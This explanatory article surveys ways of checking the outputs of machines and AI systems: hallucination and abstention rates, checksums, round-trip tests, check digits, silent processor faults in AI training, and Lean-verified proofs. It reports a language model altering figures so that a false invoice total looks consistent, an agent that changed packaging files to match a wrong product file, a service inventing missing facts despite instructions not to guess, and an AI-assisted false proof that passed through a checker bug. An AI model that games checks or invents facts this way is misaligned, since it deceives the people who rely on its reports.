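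Artificial Analysis calls this last figure the hallucination rate, and it can mislead on its own. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* lists the lowest rate on the original questions, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model can get such a low rate by refusing to answer nearly every question, so users also need to see its accuracy.

### What abstention costs

Claude Fable 5.1 gave about nine more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and about 17 more wrong ones. Gemini is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. A wrong answer may do less harm than that in brainstorming, but it does far more when a doctor is checking a dose.

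Abstaining also withholds some answers that would have been right. The *Nature* paper measures this directly for GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. In ordinary use, the model got 16.0% of the questions right and 20.8% wrong, and left 63.2% unanswered. When Kalai and colleagues told it to make its best guess every time, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about one in 11 of the extra answers was right, so abstaining was a good choice unless a wrong answer did less than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer did good.

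Ranking models by accuracy hides their error rates. An older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right in ordinary use and so ranked above GPT-5-mini, although 76.8% of its answers were wrong. Companies have a reason to prefer the higher accuracy figure. SimpleQA's designers didn't intend accuracy to be its headline result, but Google used accuracy that way when it launched Gemini 3. Customers may also favor models that guess, since they notice every refusal but rarely learn of an error that a refusal prevented.

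Some evaluations discourage guessing by subtracting wrong answers from the score. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 used such a score, and AA-Omniscience ranks models the same way. But products may still guess. In the web extraction test, the paid service Firecrawl invented 24 of 36 missing facts despite the instruction not to guess, while most of the general models invented eight or fewer.

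## Which independent checks expose a wrong output?

An independent check compares an output with something the system did not produce, such as the original file, a total printed on the same page or an answer prepared in advance. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984), Saltzer, Reed and Clark worked out where such a check belongs. Their example is a program that moves a file from computer A to computer B. The disk at A may misread the file, software at either end may copy it wrongly, a processor may make a mistake, and the network may change or lose data.

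Saltzer and colleagues preferred to check a file transfer from computer A to computer B with one test over the whole path. If engineers guarded each step separately, they would still have to trust every program along the way. In the single test, B saves the file, reads it back from its own disk and computes a checksum, a short number derived from the contents. A compares this with the checksum of the original and restarts the transfer if the two differ.

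According to the end-to-end argument, only the programs at the two ends of a transfer can confirm that the whole path worked. Checks in the middle can still save time, but they don't replace the final check. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, so resending one lost message is quicker than resending the file.

A network at MIT lacked that final check. It verified a checksum each time data moved from one gateway computer to the next, and programmers assumed this made transmission reliable. But nothing protected the data inside the gateways, and one gateway began to swap two neighbouring bytes about once every million bytes. The swaps damaged source files of an operating system, and the files' owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

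A small example shows how a checksum works, and why a very simple one would have missed that fault.

| Digits | Plain sum | Each digit multiplied by its position, then added |
|---|---|---|
| 1640 (original) | 11 | 25 |
| 1840 (a 6 became an 8) | 13 | 29 |
| 6140 (two digits swapped) | 11 | 20 |

The plain sum exposes the false 8 but not the swap, while the weighted sum exposes both. Practical checksums are much longer, so a damaged file is very unlikely to match the original checksum by chance.

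Comparing checksums doesn't work for lossy compression. A JPEG differs from the original in most of its pixels, so the two checksums won't match, whether or not a digit has changed. A checksum can confirm that a compressed file arrived intact, but the HiFiC file that decoded to the wrong row of digits would have passed that check. Enhanced photographs and summaries also differ from their sources by design, so checking any of these outputs requires comparing its meaning with that of the source.

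### Comparing before sending

The sender of a compressed picture is in the best position to check it, because the sender still has the original. The encoder can decode its own file, compare the result with the original and use more bits if something important has changed. Hofer and Böhme propose a detector that could filter out a misleading picture, compress it again at a higher bit rate or warn the viewer. They suggest it might work by comparing text descriptions of the original and the decoded version, provided the descriptions include small details.

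Judging by the SCLIC figures for JPEG AI, an encoder with a perfect comparison could use the low setting for the 35.5% of pictures that had no miscompression there, and the high setting for the rest. This would average 0.58 bits per pixel, about 23% less than using the high setting for every picture. The comparison would also identify the pictures that were still wrong at the high setting, and the encoder could send those in a conventional format.

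No comparison is perfect, but an encoder can check some details easily. For lettering, it could run OCR on both versions. Google's OCR service read the wrong digits in the HiFiC picture, so a comparison with a correct reading of the original would have exposed them. For other details, the encoder could use a question-and-answer method such as VHA and act on any single changed answer, though VHA is too slow for a phone. An encoder can also store the correction itself, as JBIG2 does with its difference image.

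The end-to-end argument requires the sender to check the picture that the recipient will see, which means using the same decoder and, for a diffusion codec, the same random noise. Until all devices decode JPEG AI files identically, a sender may approve an 8 that the recipient's phone shows as a 6.

### Small edits and round trips

An editor can avoid most of the comparison by limiting what the model can change. Suppose a ledger has 200 lines and one amount needs correcting. The model returns an instruction to replace 1,460 with 1,640 in line 12, and ordinary software applies it and copies the other 199 lines. Checksums become useful again, because those 199 lines should be identical to the originals. The user only has to read the old and new versions of line 12.

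In the tests of agents on Word documents described earlier, the best system left everything outside the requested edit unchanged in about 90% of cases. Comparing that content before and after each edit would flag most of the other 10%. The comparison wouldn't show whether the requested edit itself was right, which remained a problem for PatchWrite's one-line corrections.

Some tasks rearrange a whole document, leaving no untouched lines to compare. If the task is reversible, the user can have the model undo it and compare the result with the original, as DELEGATE-52 did to measure damage without an answer key. This round-trip test has two weaknesses as a safeguard in daily work.

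A round-trip test, which converts the output back and compares it with the input, misses errors that the reverse conversion undoes. If the correct exchange rate is 0.8 and a model uses 0.08, it turns $1,640 into €131.20. Dividing by the same wrong rate gives $1,640 again, so the test passes even though the euro amount is wrong. A model that does nothing in either direction also passes. Shrinking an enlarged photograph to compare it with the original has the same flaw, because a wrong digit in the enlargement can match the original as well as the correct one once it is shrunk.

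The test also raises a false alarm when the model damages a correct ledger while reversing it. If each direction independently damages 5% of ledgers, about half of the alarms are false. The test is most useful when a different program performs the return step, because that program is less likely to repeat the model's error or add a new one.

### Check digits, totals and order

People who no longer have the original can sometimes use redundancy, meaning information that the content contains more than once. A check digit is redundancy that someone adds on purpose. Payment cards use the Luhn formula, which works like this for the number 4617:

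1. Double every second digit, starting with the last. The 7 becomes 14 and the 6 becomes 12.
2. Add the two digits of any result above 9, so 14 becomes 5 and 12 becomes 3.
3. Add everything up: 4 + 3 + 1 + 5 = 13.
4. Append the digit that brings the sum to a multiple of ten. Here it is 7, so the full number is 46177.

The Luhn formula, which is used to check card numbers, doubles every second digit from the right, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and requires the sum of all the digits to be a multiple of ten. The number 46177 passes because 4 + 3 + 1 + 5 + 7 = 20. If a scanner misreads the 6 as an 8, the 8 doubles to 16, which becomes 7, and the sum rises to 24, so a program using the formula rejects the number. The formula catches every error in a single digit and every swap of two neighbouring digits except 09 and 90. If a program invents the whole number, it passes about one time in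 ten.

The rooms on Kriesel's construction plan had no check digits, and few everyday figures do, but many documents have totals. Suppose an invoice lists desks for 460, chairs for 780 and delivery for 400, with a total of 1,640. If a transcription program writes the total as 1,840, the lines don't add up to it. The difference of 200 could come from misreading a 6 as an 8 in the hundreds column of the total. It could also come from misreading a delivery charge of 600 as 400, so someone still has to look at the page to see which figure is wrong.

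Checking an invoice's prices against its total misses errors that cancel out. Suppose an invoice lists a single item, so the price and the total are both 1,640. If a scanner replaces the 6 with an 8 in both places, both figures become 1,840 and still match. The check can also reject a correct transcription when the invoice includes a discount or rounds its figures.

Checking the order of values gives weaker protection because it catches only errors large enough to break the sequence. It exposed the false 85 in Kriesel's cost table, but it would have missed the same 85 between 54 and 90.

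These checks lose much of their value if the model that wrote the figures can also adjust them. A language model that has learned that invoices add up might change the delivery charge to 600 so that a false total of 1,840 looks right. The agent described earlier did much the same when it repaired packaging files to match a wrong product file. An ordinary program should do the arithmetic after the model has finished. If the figures don't match, someone should check the original page rather than tell the model to make them agree, because it may invent one.

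### Planting items with known answers

Kriesel tested a scanner with a printed page of known numbers, and the same approach works for large batches of documents. A company that processes 10,000 invoices could mix in some whose totals it has already confirmed. If the system gets 2% of invoices wrong, there is a 64% chance that it will get at least one of 50 planted invoices wrong, and a 95% chance with 150. The planted invoices need the same smudges, layouts and handwriting as the real ones. Even then, they show only how often the system fails, and the company still has to find the wrong invoices among the 10,000.

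Owners of large computer fleets find processors that silently compute wrong results by running calculations with known answers. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues reported in *Cores that don't count* (2021) that Google had a few such cores per several thousand machines. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* traces missing files at Facebook to core 59 of one machine. The core correctly computed the whole-number part of 1.1⁵² as 142, but for 1.1⁵³ it returned 0 instead of 156 every time. Repeating the calculation on that core would not have exposed the fault, and neither would testing only 1.1⁵². Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors by running a large library of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines.

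Meta (2022) had run more than 68 million tests during maintenance, which took about 4 billion seconds, or 127 years of machine time. These tests still missed faults that appeared between runs or depended on different data, so Meta began running very short tests alongside normal work.

According to Meta (2025), the maintenance tests cover the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and the short tests do so within days. A newer method, Hardware Sentinel, looks for patterns in the errors that ordinary programs raise that point to one core, and it uses no test questions. Meta reports that it outperforms the testing methods by 41%. Because it relies on those errors, it can find a silent fault only if the fault sometimes causes a loud failure too.

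### Faulty processors in AI training

Training a large language model uses thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for months, so rare faults become likely. *TrainSDC* (2026) notes that Google's Gemini team estimated silent corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks. Some of these errors fade as training continues, while others leave lasting damage. An error that is larger when it occurs isn't always more harmful. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that silent corruption usually comes from a hidden defect that produces errors only under certain conditions or after enough wear.

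*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 faulty GPUs at ByteDance. Testing before deployment had caught only a quarter of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the faulty GPUs, because many fail only on particular operations or ranges of numbers. The symptoms can also look like software bugs. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state, and the training error jumped in six of them, not always at the same step.

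Their system, SDCHunter, replays the real work instead of asking test questions:

1. Engineers make training deterministic, so that healthy GPUs given the same data produce exactly the same bits. This includes fixing the order of additions, because computers round after each one. It has almost no effect on speed.
2. When training crashes or behaves strangely, the system divides the cluster into two halves and gives both the same data.
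3. It compares checksums of intermediate results. If one group of GPUs differs from the rest, the system removes it and training resumes.
4. It then repeats the calculation on the suspect group and a healthy one, and follows the results layer by layer to the first difference, which identifies the faulty GPU.

As with Schneider's paired processors, any difference reveals a fault. Zheng and colleagues compared SDCHunter with other methods on real faulty GPUs and on errors they injected.

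| Method | Real faulty GPUs found | Injected faults found | Average training steps before detection | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-Burn, a stress test | 20% | – | – | – |
| Vendor's hardware tools | 30% | – | – | – |
| Watching overall training measures | 25% | 16–17% | 109–127 | 0% |
| Checking optimiser values against calculated limits | 50% | 33% | 25 | 1% |
| SDCHunter | 100% | 91% | 3 | 3.9% |
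| Saving and comparing every result | 100% | 100% | 0 | over 1,000% |

SDCHunter's 100% on real GPUs means little, because the test set was probably the GPUs it had already found. Every figure in the real-GPU column is a multiple of 2.5%, or one in 40, and SDCHunter had found exactly 40 faulty GPUs in production. Its 91% on injected faults is a better guide.

SDCHunter also starts only after a person or program detects an anomaly, so a GPU that slightly worsens a model without causing a crash or a jump in the training error would not trigger a replay. Rare faults are also hard to confirm, because while some of the defective GPUs gave a wrong result in every replay, others did so in only one of 100 million. Zheng and colleagues hope to reduce the overhead of the comparison enough to run it all the time.

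Another approach is to repair the damage without finding the faulty GPU. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) use a lightweight detector to flag potentially harmful model updates, then recompute the latest training step. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. Recomputing suits a temporary fault, but a defect like the one in core 59 would produce the same error again unless another device did the recalculation.

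### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics allows a much stricter check, because every step of a proof has to follow fixed rules. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that a formal proof spells out those steps, down to the foundations of mathematics, in a language that a computer can verify. Suppose a proof goes from a × b = a × c to b = c. This step is valid only if a is not zero. In Lean, the formal language most popular with mathematicians, the software rejects the step unless the author also proves that a is not zero, a condition that a human referee could easily overlook.

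Formal proofs used to take too much work for most results. People spent about 20 work-years on a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. In 2026, Anthropic's AI wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct on four grounds:

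1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles, as dozens of people confirmed.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly the statement in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accept every step.

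These checks were quick. Nanoda, one of the independent checkers, took about 28 minutes to check the full proof (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Rubinstein repeated the checks on his university's servers, also found no errors, and confirmed that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The axiom check matters because an author could otherwise add the desired conclusion as an assumption.

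### Can the proof checker be wrong?

Lean accepts a proof only if it passes the kernel, a small program that checks each step. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that users should also run other checkers, in the hope that they won't share a bug. That hope failed in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about a sequence of numbers. The proof exploited a bug in the kernel, and a week-old version of nanoda, another checker, also accepted it.

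Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, was sceptical of independent checkers and knew of no case in which one had caught a false proof that got past a kernel. Lean's creator, De Moura (2026), defended them in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. He pointed out that Lean's kernel and the checker Nanoda had unrelated bugs, and that the false proof needed both. Nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof. De Moura's argument is convincing up to a point, but AI systems have become good at finding such bugs, which makes it easier to find one in each checker.

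Lean's developers responded by releasing formally verified checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in the checker's own code but not in the software that compiles and runs it. Con-ron, a translation of con-leche into another programming language, guards against those mistakes because the two versions are unlikely to share a compiler bug. In a small example of the fail-stop principle, the release also includes a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, where previously it might have returned a wrong answer.

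### Proving the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the author meant. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians, gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. It still compiles, because Lean accepts a false statement as long as nobody tries to prove it.

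Anyone attempting a proof would soon discover that mistake. A statement that is wrong in the other direction is more dangerous, because it may be true and easy to prove. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately built such a statement from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version replaced exact equality with a subtraction, and in Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero. Since 6 − 20 then equals 0, the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20, and for every larger even number. Six kernel checks accepted the proof. Trying the statement on 20 exposed the flaw immediately, so working through a few cases is a quick way to test a formal statement.

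Honest releases can mislead in a similar way. In October 2026, OpenAI published hundreds of mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of 290 theorems, the code does not state the paper's main result. OpenAI never said that it did, but a reader who heard only that the papers came with Lean proofs might assume so.

The written proof may also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the two for OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow and found that they do not correspond. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved. But the check does not verify the written proof, which could contain an error that the AI avoided or repaired during translation.

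So people still have to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had done this before the proof existed. The classification of finite simple groups, a huge result in algebra, recently received an AI-written formal proof, and the relevant definitions take up about 5,600 lines. When the Xena post appeared, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

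Formal statements about programs have the same weakness. If a statement requires only that a sorting program return a list in ascending order, the program can satisfy it by returning an empty list. The statement must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. For a photograph or a summary, nobody knows how to write a complete statement of what the output must preserve.

### What each check catches and costs

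| Check | Catches | Misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Almost any change to data that should stay identical | Changes of meaning in lossy or generated output | Negligible |
| Comparison before sending | Changes that the comparison covers | Other details, and differences in the recipient's decoder | One decoding and comparison per picture, plus extra data for some |
| Targeted edit | Accidental changes elsewhere in the file | A wrong value in the edit itself | A short read |
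| Round trip | Damage that the return step does not undo | Errors that reverse themselves | Roughly double the work, with false alarms |
| Check digit | Any single wrong digit | About one in ten invented numbers | One digit, added in advance |
| Total | Any single wrong figure | Errors that cancel out | Negligible |
| Planted items | A high overall error rate | Rare faults, and which real outputs are wrong | Extra items to prepare and process |
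| Replay on other hardware | 91% of injected faults in one test | Faults that cause no visible anomaly | About 4% more running time |
| Formal proof | Any invalid step, unless the checkers have bugs | A statement that doesn't say what people meant | Writing the proof and reading the statement |

Checks that take little effort are worth running on every document that allows them. A firm can test all its invoices against their totals and spend its staff's time on the mismatches. For pictures and recordings, the most informative check is a comparison with the original, which many people delete to save space. Keeping the original takes some storage, but no later check can replace it, so it is worth keeping at least until someone has checked the compressed or enhanced version.
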